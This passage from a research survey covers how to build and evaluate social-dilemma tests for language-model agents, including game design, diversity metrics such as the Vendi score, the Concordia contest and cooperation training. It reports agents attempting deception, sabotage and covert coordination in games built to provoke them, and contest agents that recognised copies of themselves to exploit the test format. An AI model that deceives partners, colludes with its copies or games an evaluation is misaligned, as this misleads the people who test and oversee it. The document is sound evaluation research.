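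Some evidence suggests that readers can recover a simpler hidden property. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) gave one character in each scenario one of two motives, such as supporting a colleague or secretly undermining them, and had simulated agents act out the story. Ten people independently read each of 300 sampled simulations, and their majority verdict matched the assigned motive in 97% of them. The researchers had deliberately made the scenarios clear-cut, and picking one of two motives is easier than ranking four outcomes for two players. But the same design can be applied directly to payoffs, by hiding the label, having several people read the finished scenario, and counting how often they recover it.

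### Changing a game to bring out a behaviour

Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, start from the behaviour they want to see. A user types in a description, such as "betrayal", and a language model breaks it down into more specific behaviours and writes criteria for recognising them. The system then picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135, or invents new ones, and proposes changes of three kinds:

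- **Rules:** in an auction, a player with 100 coins bids on three items. The original game rejects bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they add up to more than 100. The changed game checks each bid separately, which creates a loophole.
- **Partners:** in a public goods game, the other players contribute more after the focal agent has twice contributed a lot, which gives it a reason to feign generosity.
- **Context:** the focal agent's instructions tell it to honour an agreement, so that breaking the agreement is clearly a betrayal.

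Another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the code. The result is a working game, so the system can test it by running one scripted player that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. It rejects the scenario if their actions or outcomes are identical. A separate validation step is meant to remove games in which ordinary sensible play already wins, and to ensure that the players' instructions include the relevant norms.

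The catalogue yielded 436 promising pairings of a game with one of six behaviours. The system accepted 240 designs, produced working code for 183 and validated 177 (73.8% of those accepted). For newly invented games, it validated only 27 of 105 accepted designs (25.7%), and Gu and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the lack of existing code to build on. The new games added some situations that the catalogue lacked, such as one in which rival treasure hunters hold complementary clues and can secretly pool them.

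Five models then played each of the 204 scenarios three times, with instructions to win. The middle column below shows how often they attempted the behaviour. A high rate doesn't prove that the changes caused the behaviour, so the last column gives the difference in percentage points, with the 95% interval, between 60 of the changed games and matched controls without the change.

| Behaviour | Attempts, all scenarios | Difference from matched controls |
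|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Exploitation of loopholes | 30.3% | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Deception | 54.8% | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
| Average | 45.2% | +10.9 (4.2 to 18.1) |

The changes worked on average, but the evidence for cooperation is weak. The interval includes zero, and the rate of completed cooperation, as opposed to attempts, rose by only 1.8 points. The other 117 validated catalogue scenarios had no valid control, in some cases because agents had no opportunity for the behaviour without the change.

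Most scenarios also change several things at once, with 168 of the 177 combining at least two kinds of change. In the auction, attempts to use the loophole rose from 2 of 15 games to 13 of 15, but the changed version also told players about the new rule and replaced a partner run by a language model with a scripted one, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. To learn whether agents respond to rules or to partners, a tester would have to change them one at a time.

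The attempt rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs elsewhere, because the designers chose the games to provoke it. A collection like this is better suited to finding situations where an agent misbehaves.

Programmed partners also have to be believable. Human reviewers judged only 13 of 30 episodes with fully scripted partners to be realistic. Gu and colleagues then used hybrid partners, which follow a script when a certain event occurs and otherwise let a language model decide. Reviewers judged 29 of 30 of those episodes realistic. The improvement is large, but the scripted episodes came from 30 different games and the hybrid ones from only six. The first two reviewers also agreed on only about half of the scripted episodes and two thirds of the hybrid ones, so a third reviewer decided the rest.

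Hybrid partners can still behave inconsistently. In one trading game, the focal agent refused the partner's proposal for a two-stage exchange, and the language model playing the partner announced that cooperation was over. A few turns later the focal agent accepted the plan, and the script made the promised concession because it had no record of the announcement.

A focal agent can also misunderstand a new game. In an invented game called Lantern Berths, the agent mistook the number of players in a berth for information about payoffs. When another player entered the same berth, it wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and it tried to recruit partners because of this belief. A count of its attempts at covert coordination would include those that resulted from misreading the rules.

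## Measuring how different the scenarios are

A language model asked for many scenarios tends to keep writing the same few. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts from two versions of Llama-3-8B. The version trained to follow instructions gave answers that fell into an average of 2.6 groups with distinct meanings, compared with 8.1 for the version without that training. But the answers from the version without that training were much worse, with an average quality score of 1.3 against 7.6. Testers who want usable scenarios will therefore mostly rely on models trained to follow instructions, which repeat themselves more, so they need to measure how many different tests a thousand new scenarios contain.

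Many of the available measures come from red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. An automated search that finds one such input tends to keep producing variants of it, so researchers needed a way to score the repetition and penalise it.

### Four borrowed measures

Self-BLEU looks for shared phrases. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text t in a set V against all the others and takes the average:

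Self-BLEU(V) = mean over t in V of BLEU(t, V without t)

A low score means that the texts share few phrases. The score tends to rise with the size of the set, because a text is more likely to share a phrase with one of 999 others than with one of nine. To compare sets of different sizes, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, average the score over subsets W that all contain k texts:

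Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = mean over k-text subsets W of V of Self-BLEU(W)

In practice they draw 100 such subsets at random from each set.

Mean embedding distance compares meanings. An embedding model turns a text x into a list of numbers, φ(x), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common, which gives

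mean distance = average over all pairs x, x′ of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

This catches a paraphrase that shares no phrases with the original, but it hardly distinguishes a varied set from a very varied one. If a large set divides evenly into unrelated groups, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

A search can also raise the mean distance without finding anything new. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that a search rewarded for distance from everything it has found can keep earning the reward by repeating one odd text, because another copy barely changes the average of a long history. They instead compare each new text with the 16 earlier texts most similar to it. When they compared with the whole history, mean distance rose slightly, from 0.391 to 0.411, but their other measures of variety fell.

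One of those other measures was the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from the way ecologists count species. The user chooses a function that gives the similarity of any two items, usually from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The similarities of n items form an n × n table K. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers λ that are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is

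VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), with 0 ln 0 counted as 0

For four scenarios, the calculation goes as follows.

| Four scenarios | Eigenvalues of K/4 | −Σ λ ln λ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ln 2 | 2 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ln 4 | 4 |

The score is thus an effective number of different scenarios. It also depends on how evenly the set is spread across them. A set with ninety copies of one scenario and ten of an unrelated one scores 1.38 rather than 2.

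Coverage of a grid needs no similarity function. The tester lays out categories in advance, sorts the items into them and counts the cells that contain something. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of request, which makes 154 cells. If B is the set of all cells and R the set of filled ones,

coverage = |R| / |B|

Quality-diversity search, the family of methods behind this measure, keeps the best item found for each cell. Adding up the quality scores of those items gives the QD-Score:

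QD-Score = Σ r(x) over the items x kept in the grid

In red-teaming, r measures how harmful the model's response was. For social scenarios, it could be the share of independent readers who correctly identify the intended payoffs, so that a badly written prisoner's dilemma would add little even if it were the only scenario in its cell. Measuring coverage requires the tester to specify which differences count, and differences left out of the grid don't affect the result.

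### Checking the measures against known sets

Researchers mostly use these scores without checking them. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets whose diversity they controlled. They distinguished variety (the number of categories in a set), balance (how evenly the items are spread over the categories) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). In each test, they used five sets of 10,000 items that differed in one of these properties and checked whether a measure put the five sets in the right order.

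Six measures did so almost perfectly for all three properties on artificial data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier work, had about half the rank correlation on Wikipedia that it had on artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The best single choice was Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and measures its structure. Its rank correlation on Wikipedia averaged 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score, their second recommendation for general use. Scenarios are much longer than sentences, so the measures might rank differently on them.

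The choice of embedding model also mattered. With a model that captures writing style, the measures no longer tracked differences in topic. With an ordinary embedding model, they would probably miss differences in payoffs, since there is no particular reason to expect such a model to capture them.

### One game in ten settings

Suppose a tester has ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, on topics such as patents, hospital supplies and fishing, all with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the similarity between any two texts is 0.2, the Vendi score is 8.8, near the maximum of ten. If the tester compares payoffs instead, every pair has a similarity of 1 and the score is 1. An agent that has learned to defect in one of these games can do the same in the other nine without learning anything new.

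The opposite can happen with the story of the two farms that share a pond, because one added sentence can change the game:

| Sentence added to the story | Best choice if the neighbour pumps only by day | Best choice if the neighbour pumps day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day and night | Day and night |
| A $1,500 grant for pumping only by day | Day and night | Only by day |
| A $3,000 grant for pumping only by day | Only by day | Only by day |
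| A $3,000 fine for pumping at night while the neighbour doesn't | Only by day | Day and night |

A best response is the best choice against a given move. The similarity of two versions can be defined as the share of their two best responses that match. The version without a payment then has a similarity of 0 to the version with the larger grant and ½ to each of the other two. The eigenvalues for all four versions are ½, ¼, ¼ and 0, and the Vendi score is 2.8. A stricter rule, under which two versions are similar only if both best responses match, would give a score of 4.

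| Set of scenarios | Assumed similarity of any two texts | Vendi score by text | Vendi score by best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prisoner's dilemmas in ten settings | 0.2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| The pond without a payment and with the $3,000 grant | 0.97 | 1.1 | 2 |
| All four versions of the pond | 0.97 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

A program that removed near-duplicates by their text would delete three of the four pond stories and keep all ten prisoner's dilemmas.

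Real checks of generated scenarios have the same limitation. YS and colleagues used embeddings to confirm that their 160 workplace scenarios overlap little in meaning, within and between the eight industries. But in all 160, agents must pass on some facts and withhold others. The check supports the claim that the stories vary, but it would give much the same result if the underlying social problem were identical each time.

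Textual variety is still useful. Earlier experiments found large changes in behaviour when only the name of a game or its action labels changed, so ten settings for one game are a reasonable test of whether an agent's behaviour stays the same when it should. The four versions of the pond test whether the agent adapts when a different payment scheme calls for it. If a tester reports a single diversity score for a mixed collection, readers can't tell which of these the collection can test. Combining the ten settings with the four payment schemes would give 40 scenarios, and the tester could then report one score for the texts and another for the best responses.

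The tester could also measure strategic similarity by comparing the payoffs themselves, after rescaling them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten then makes no difference, as it should. This measure also separates prisoner's dilemmas with temptation payoffs of 5 and 7. The two games have the same one-shot best responses, but taking turns defecting yields a higher average payoff than steady cooperation only when the temptation is 7.

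On the other hand, two games with temptations of 2.9 and 3.1 have nearly identical payoffs. With a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, the first is a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma, so the best response to a cooperator differs. An agent that misses the difference loses only 0.1 of a point, so a tester who cares about the size of mistakes might reasonably call the games near-duplicates, but a tester who wants to know whether the agent can tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma needs both.

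### Classes and families of games

A simpler approach is to sort games by the order of their payoffs. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the four payoffs T, R, P and S can be ranked in 24 ways if no two are equal. Swapping the names of the actions exchanges T with S and R with P, so the 24 orders form 12 pairs, and each pair is one class of game. A set of ten prisoner's dilemmas covers one of the 12 classes, or 8%. The four versions of the pond cover four, or 33%.

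Covering all 12 classes isn't always desirable. Most of them are not social dilemmas, and a test of cooperation may need many examples from a few classes. The classes also do not apply directly to games with more players or more actions. For those games, testers generally use looser families such as public goods games, trust games, auctions and bargaining.

A family doesn't specify what supports cooperation in a particular case. Two trust games can call for different behaviour if a contract protects the investor in one and only reputation protects the investor in the other. Mechanism templates specify these arrangements and can form a second axis of the grid. For example, Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of contracts, reputation and other arrangements combined four games with six conditions and filled all 24 cells. Social Arena's 600 templates have only one strategic category, how far the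 interests conflict, so a collection could fill all of them without including an enforceable contract.

### Partners who call for different responses

The partners in a test can behave very differently even when the best response to each is the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round, constant defection is the best response both to a partner who always cooperates and to one who always defects. Tit for tat looks just like constant cooperation to an agent that cooperates, but the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate.

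Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, built a measure on this observation for cooperative games such as Overcooked, an earlier version of the kitchen game described above. They first trained a pool of candidate partners, rewarding each for particular events in the game as well as for the shared task. For every candidate, they also trained an agent to play as well as possible with it. They then counted how often each event happened while this second agent played, which gave a list of numbers θ describing the best response. For a set of partners, the similarity table and the score are

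K(i, j) = θ(i) · θ(j), and BR-Div = det(K)

where det is the determinant of the table. If the lists are scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 when the best responses have nothing in common and 0 when any two are the same. The researchers chose the test partners by sampling many subsets of the pool and keeping the one with the highest score. As expected, the subset had more varied best responses than one chosen for the variety of the partners' own behaviour.

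The determinant works for picking a fixed number of partners but is awkward for comparing sets because, as Friedman and Dieng note, a single duplicate makes it zero. With the three partners above (always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat), two of the best responses are the same, so the determinant is 0. The Vendi score for the same similarities is 1.9, which better describes a set with two kinds of partner.

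*ZSC-Eval* also divides an agent's reward with each partner by what the best response earns with that partner. Otherwise, partners that allow high rewards would dominate the average. An agent that always cooperates would get 30/30 = 1 with tit for tat, 30/50 = 0.6 with the unconditional cooperator and 0/10 = 0 with the defector.

To see whether the resulting tests were realistic, the team ranked five training methods by their results with people in two kitchens and compared that ranking with three automatic ones:

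| Partners in the automatic test | Rank agreement with people, first kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by best-response diversity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, an agreement of 0.90 means that two adjacent methods have swapped ranks, so the first kitchen provides little evidence. The second kitchen provides stronger evidence. Neither result isolates the effect of the selection rule, because the partners in the top row also came from a different training procedure.

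To use the measure in mixed-motive games, testers must decide which response counts as correct, which they don't have to do in cooperative games. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to exploit it, and few testers want to treat that as the correct answer. If the desired response is instead to cooperate with anyone who reciprocates or cooperates freely, and to stop cooperating with a defector, then the unconditional cooperator is grouped with tit for tat instead of with the defector. The diversity of a set of partners therefore depends on what the tester wants the agent to do. Training a best response to every candidate partner is also much harder when the partner is a language model that negotiates in free text, though it is feasible in a small kitchen game.

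### Whether a higher score finds more failures

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) uses the number of unique words in a program's outputs as a rough guide to the quality of a test suite, citing earlier studies that linked varied outputs to finding more faults. In more recent results, the relationship between a test's diversity and the number of failures it finds is less simple.

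Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, ran over a million tests on chatbots and in-car assistants. One search method looked only for failures, while two others also rewarded tests whose embeddings were far from the nearest failure already in their archive. The diversified searches found fewer failures but covered a broader range of failure types on all five systems. On an open-source navigation assistant running GPT-5, the failure-only search found an average of 209 failures, the better-balanced diversified search 116, and random search 56. On one industrial car-control system, also with GPT-5, the diversified searches did no better than random.

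A search that rewards diversity finds fewer failures but more kinds of failure. This is usually a good trade for a developer who wants to repair an agent, because the two-hundredth example of the same mistake adds little. When it is, the raw number of failures is the wrong way to judge a collection of scenarios.

Diversity between models can also predict whether they will fail together, which matters when testers assemble a background population from several models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how differently two models produce their answers from the length of the program needed to turn one model's response into the other's. Across 38 models and ten families of benchmarks, pairs that differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answer, even after controlling for the meaning of their responses and their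 capability. The association was modest, averaging −0.22. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those with a high Vendi score on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than random groups of equal ability. The benchmark questions had right answers, and models that make different factual mistakes may still treat a trusting partner the same way.

### Whether a higher score predicts better generalisation

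The most thorough study of this question concerns training data for mathematics and logical inference. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 300 training sets of controlled size from a common pool, trained a model on each, and tested it on benchmarks unlike the training data. Several diversity scores predicted the results. The rank correlations below are for sets of 100,000 mathematics problems.

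| Diversity measure | Rank correlation with results on unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Variety of word pairs | 0.74 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 |
| Vendi score with text embeddings | 0.75 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, as labelled by a language model | 0.81 |
| Vendi score with gradients | 0.90 |

The last measure keeps the Vendi formula but uses a similarity function that compares gradients. The gradient of an example describes how a model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. Two problems count as similar if their gradients, computed on a small model, point in similar directions, even if the problems are worded very differently.

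Jung, Han and colleagues then built two sets of examples to test two kinds of variety separately. One had many patterns of reasoning but few characters and topics, and the other had many characters but few patterns of reasoning. With 10,000 examples each, the text-based Vendi score was higher for the set with many characters (24.5 against 22.0), while the gradient-based score was higher for the set with many patterns (63.2 against 51.9). Models trained on the set with many patterns scored 54.8 on unseen benchmarks, and those trained on the set with many characters scored 38.2.

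This is close to the contrast between the ten settings and the four ponds, and it is the best evidence that a diversity score should follow the structure of a problem. But the evidence is about mathematics, comes from small models, and concerns what makes a good training set. A good test set may need different properties. To check the idea for cooperation, researchers would need to build two equally large training sets of games, one with a low diversity score for best responses and one with a high score, train the same model on each, and compare how the two trained models behave in games that neither set contained.

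Work on training partners offers a weaker hint. In *ZSC-Eval*, increasing the number of training partners from 12 to 36 clearly helped only in kitchens where the cooks had several recipes to coordinate. It also helped less when the agents were tested with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger populations still contained too few experts who differed from each other. If so, the agents could learn little new from most of the added partners.

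## Held-out tests after development or training

Contest organisers, and researchers who train an agent themselves, know which situations were used for development or training, so they can state exactly how the test situations differ. The text used earlier to train the underlying language model remains unknown, but the agents being compared usually all start from the same model.

A held-out score alone doesn't measure the effect of a shift. Suppose training raises an agent's score from 40 to 80 in the situations it trained on, and it then scores 50 in new situations. If it scored 40 in the new situations before training, a quarter of the improvement carried over, but if it already scored 50 there, none did. A tester therefore needs scores from before and after training in both kinds of situation, and studies often report only some of these four scores.

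### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. For two months, participants could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios, and Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025. All teams used the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and agents could call it only a limited number of times at each step, so no team could gain an advantage by spending more on computing.

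The scenarios came from five substrates. Before the contest began, the designers gave each substrate tags for the abilities they thought it would require.

| Substrate | What happens | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
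| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour dispute | Workers choose each day between striking and earning a wage | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |

The formal version of the test scores cooperation directly, but the contest ranked agents by what they earned for themselves. The designers tried to build situations in which an agent could earn a lot only by finding deals that also benefited others. They rescaled earnings so that 0 was the lowest amount theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 was the highest.

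The average score was 0.426, which is not a cooperation rate. If the highest possible payoff in a prisoner's dilemma is 5, for defecting against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation pays each player 3, two players who always cooperate score only 3/5, or 0.6. Scores varied a lot between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9.

Only five of the 25 agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent", and most did about as well or significantly worse. Two months of work on the code around the model therefore gave most teams no clear benefit in new scenarios.

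### What the tags add

Smith and colleagues estimated how each scenario tag changed an agent's expected score. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a separate analysis, they estimated each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

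The designers chose the tags in advance, so they couldn't fit them to the results. Almost any difficult conversation involves some persuasion, and someone who had seen the scores could attach the persuasion tag to whichever scenarios went badly. Choosing the tags first meant the results could have contradicted the designers' prediction that these abilities would make scenarios harder.

Fixing the tags doesn't separate their effects, though. Convention following appears only in the reality show, so its estimated effect could come from anything else that makes the reality show hard. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all appear only in the pub, so poor results there could be due to any of the three. The estimate for persuasion is more reliable because persuasion appears in four substrates, but only haggling is left for comparison.

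The tags also allow comparisons among held-out scenarios. These comparisons indicate which situations were hard for the agents, but the same situations may have been just as hard during development. A loss caused by distribution shift would appear as a larger drop from development to evaluation in the tagged scenarios, and Smith and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Overfitting and other reasons for the drop

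The evidence that scores dropped in the final evaluation comes from the participants' own reports. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have overfitted by tuning their agents to details of the public scenarios. The daily scores made this easy. Teams made 878 submission attempts, watched the leaderboard, and adjusted their agents to what seemed to be working for others.

Some of the drop would have appeared even if the final scenarios had been no different from the earlier ones. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of its agent, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring version will score about 0.09 above its true level on average, and the team will probably keep it. When the organisers test it again, its score is likely to fall although nothing has changed. Teams did complain that the leaderboard was volatile.

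However, the description, rules and partners all changed together. All the development partners offered an opportunity to cooperate, but some of the new ones did not. Participants also reported that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which made earlier scores a poor guide to later ones.

The organisers released the scenarios and the agents' code, so researchers could still run the missing comparison. They could have the same agents play a public scenario with only the place changed, then only the number of players, then only the partners.

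Held-out scenarios also can't prevent agents from exploiting a test's format. The organisers had announced that copies of an agent would sometimes be in the majority. Two teams built agents that tried to recognise copies of themselves and treat them differently, which would be of little use where copies rarely meet. Those agents finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, including the baseline.

A final round came closer to changing only the partners. The five highest-ranked agents and the baseline played each other, and the organisers ranked them again by Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons.

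| Agent | Main idea | Rank of 26 in held-out scenarios | Rank of 6 in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | Choose a personality suited to the opponents | 1 | 6 |
| FluffyAgent | Build a model of the situation and the players, then reason from it | 2 | 2 |
| Super Agent | Consider each partner's character and avoid risk | 3 | 4 |
| CGCal | Look for common ground without forgetting one's own profit | 4 | 1 |
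| Loss-aversion agent | Choose the action with the smallest expected loss | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 16 | 5 |

MegaMind fell from first to last, even though it was designed to adapt to opponents. Only 26 Elo points separated the top five agents in the held-out scenarios. On the usual scale, the first would beat the fifth in about 54% of comparisons, so their original order was partly luck. MegaMind came fourth under three other ways of combining the final results. Still, a ranking based mainly on the organisers' partners was a poor guide to how the leading agents would do with each other.

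The main reason not to apply these scores to current agents is that the shared model, Gemma 2 9B, was small in 2024 and is far less capable than current frontier models. Participants named the model's behaviour and reasoning as their greatest obstacle, and they often saw an agent say one thing and then do another. The contest's design is still useful, and repeating it with a current model would show whether persuasion and conventions are still hard.

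### Training an agent to handle greedy partners

The Concordia teams wrote code around a fixed model, while other researchers change the model itself. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player dilemmas. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B. In the second, players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In the third, they divide coins after exchanging messages about how much the coins are worth to them.

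The second game is a social dilemma because, when the players together claim more of an item than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. For example, there might be ten hats, worth 10 points each to the first player and 1 to the second, and ten books with the values reversed.

| | Second player claims only the books | Second player claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **First player claims only the hats** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
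| **First player claims everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

Claiming everything earns a player 5 more points whatever the other player does, but if both players claim everything, both lose 45 points. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with new rules and a new story.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward made the models greedy in all three games. Piche and colleagues also found that these greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that cooperated too readily at low reasoning effort. A developer who trains an agent to do well for its own user may therefore unintentionally make it less cooperative.

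Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average from the same position. Write A₁(t) for the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) for its partner's. Ordinary training weights the action by A₁(t), and the new method weights it by

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

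where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, which is at most 1, gives recent rounds more weight. Suppose βγ is 1 and cooperating loses the agent 1 point of advantage while bringing its partner 2. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent and the sum is +1, the weight is −1 + 2 = +1, so training encourages the cooperative action. If they have gone badly and the sum is −1, the weight is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help partners who have treated it well and to stop helping those who haven't.

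Piche and colleagues trained agents by having them play against their current selves and stored copies of their past selves. In tests with different partners, the agents earned high joint payoffs with cooperative ones and resisted exploitation by greedy ones. The researchers then froze a trained agent and let a new one learn to play against it. The new agent couldn't find a way to exploit the frozen one and moved towards cooperation instead.

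That last test is a dynamic evaluation in Trivedi and colleagues' sense. But it paired the agent with a new partner in a game the agent had practised. An agent that has learned when to punish in the hats game may not recognise the same dilemma in a conversation about a loan.

### Training on one game and testing on others

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, also changed the game between training and test. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner. A "utilitarian" version received the sum of both players' payoffs as its reward. A "deontological" version, trained to follow a rule, lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The actions were called action1 and action2 in training and action3 and action4 in the test.

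The test used four other games and a partner who moved at random, so payoffs, partner and labels all changed. The table shows the two players' combined payoff for each outcome. Its last two columns give the average combined payoff from each action, assuming the partner cooperates half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Average if the agent cooperates | Average if it defects |
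|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian agent cooperated almost all the time in every game. An agent that maximised the combined payoff would do the same in the first three. In Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones, always cooperating makes no difference to the combined payoff on average. Only the last game distinguishes maximising the combined payoff from always cooperating, and there the agent kept cooperating although both players would have earned four times as much by defecting together.

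The deontological agent almost never defected on a partner who had just cooperated in any of the games, so it generalised well by the standard of its own rule. But the rule suits the prisoner's dilemma, and following it in the last game stops the players from reaching the outcome that is best for both. Both agents behaved the same way after a change that should have altered their behaviour.

Further tests suggest that the agents had partly learned to respond to the prompt's labels and layout. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, an agent trained to be selfish kept choosing action2 and so looked moral, while the moral agents looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The main test used new labels but still listed cooperation first in the table, so an agent that had only learned to prefer the first row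 would pass. The agents behaved much as in training when the same payoffs were described in prose, but their choices were closer to random when the dilemma was about whether to clean the house with a flatmate.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar for the results to prove that the agents generalise. This criticism is fair for the first three new games, but the defective coordination game differs enough from the training games to be informative, and its result counts against the utilitarian agent.

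*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, tested a much larger change. It also trained an agent on purely numerical games with moral rewards, but then tested it in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games that matched the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity, the type Tennant and colleagues used, didn't transfer. If the result holds more widely, the choice of training game matters a great deal. However, 35% is the best case, and avoiding harmful actions is only one part of cooperating.

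### Two versions of the same conversation

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that an agent would fail by always choosing the first option. Each of its 180 scenarios has two versions that look the same from outside but differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. For example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. In one version she can attend and only wants Leo to review a slide, and in the other she can't attend and Leo has to present. An agent playing Leo that makes the same offer in both versions must fail at least one.

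After the conversation, each character separately records the agreed plan. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan meets both characters' conditions. A language model then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for instance that nobody invented facts or claimed authority they lacked. An attempt succeeds if it passes both checks.

The team also used the paired versions for training, rewarding the agent for reaching the point where its plan depends on the facts. After each turn, the training program prompts the agent for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The agent receives 0.25 if the plan fits its own version and, once the private fact is revealed, another 0.10 if the plan from the other version would not fit. Before Maya answers, Leo may intend to review the slide in both versions, which scores 0.25 in the first and 0 in the second. After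 she answers, the right plan scores 0.35 in each. That turn therefore adds 0.10 in the first version and 0.35 in the second, and the final turn adds the remaining 0.65 of a full reward of 1.

The scenarios fall into six families, such as dividing a bill or arranging a meeting. Each family contributed 16 scenarios to training, 4 to development and 10 to the test. The table shows the percentage of 240 test conversations that passed each check. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that give the whole reward at the end.

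| Training of Qwen3-8B | Plan works | Conversation supports it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 25.8 | 20.4 |
| PPO | 50.0 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 52.9 | 31.3 | 26.3 |
| Paired versions | 52.9 | 35.4 | 28.3 |

Successes rose from 49 to 68 out of 240, mostly because the conversations supported the plans more often. The success rate rose from 30% to 52.5% when a buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity, but stayed at 17.5% when people had to divide a resource. The lead over GRPO was only five conversations, and GRPO used half as many training scenarios.

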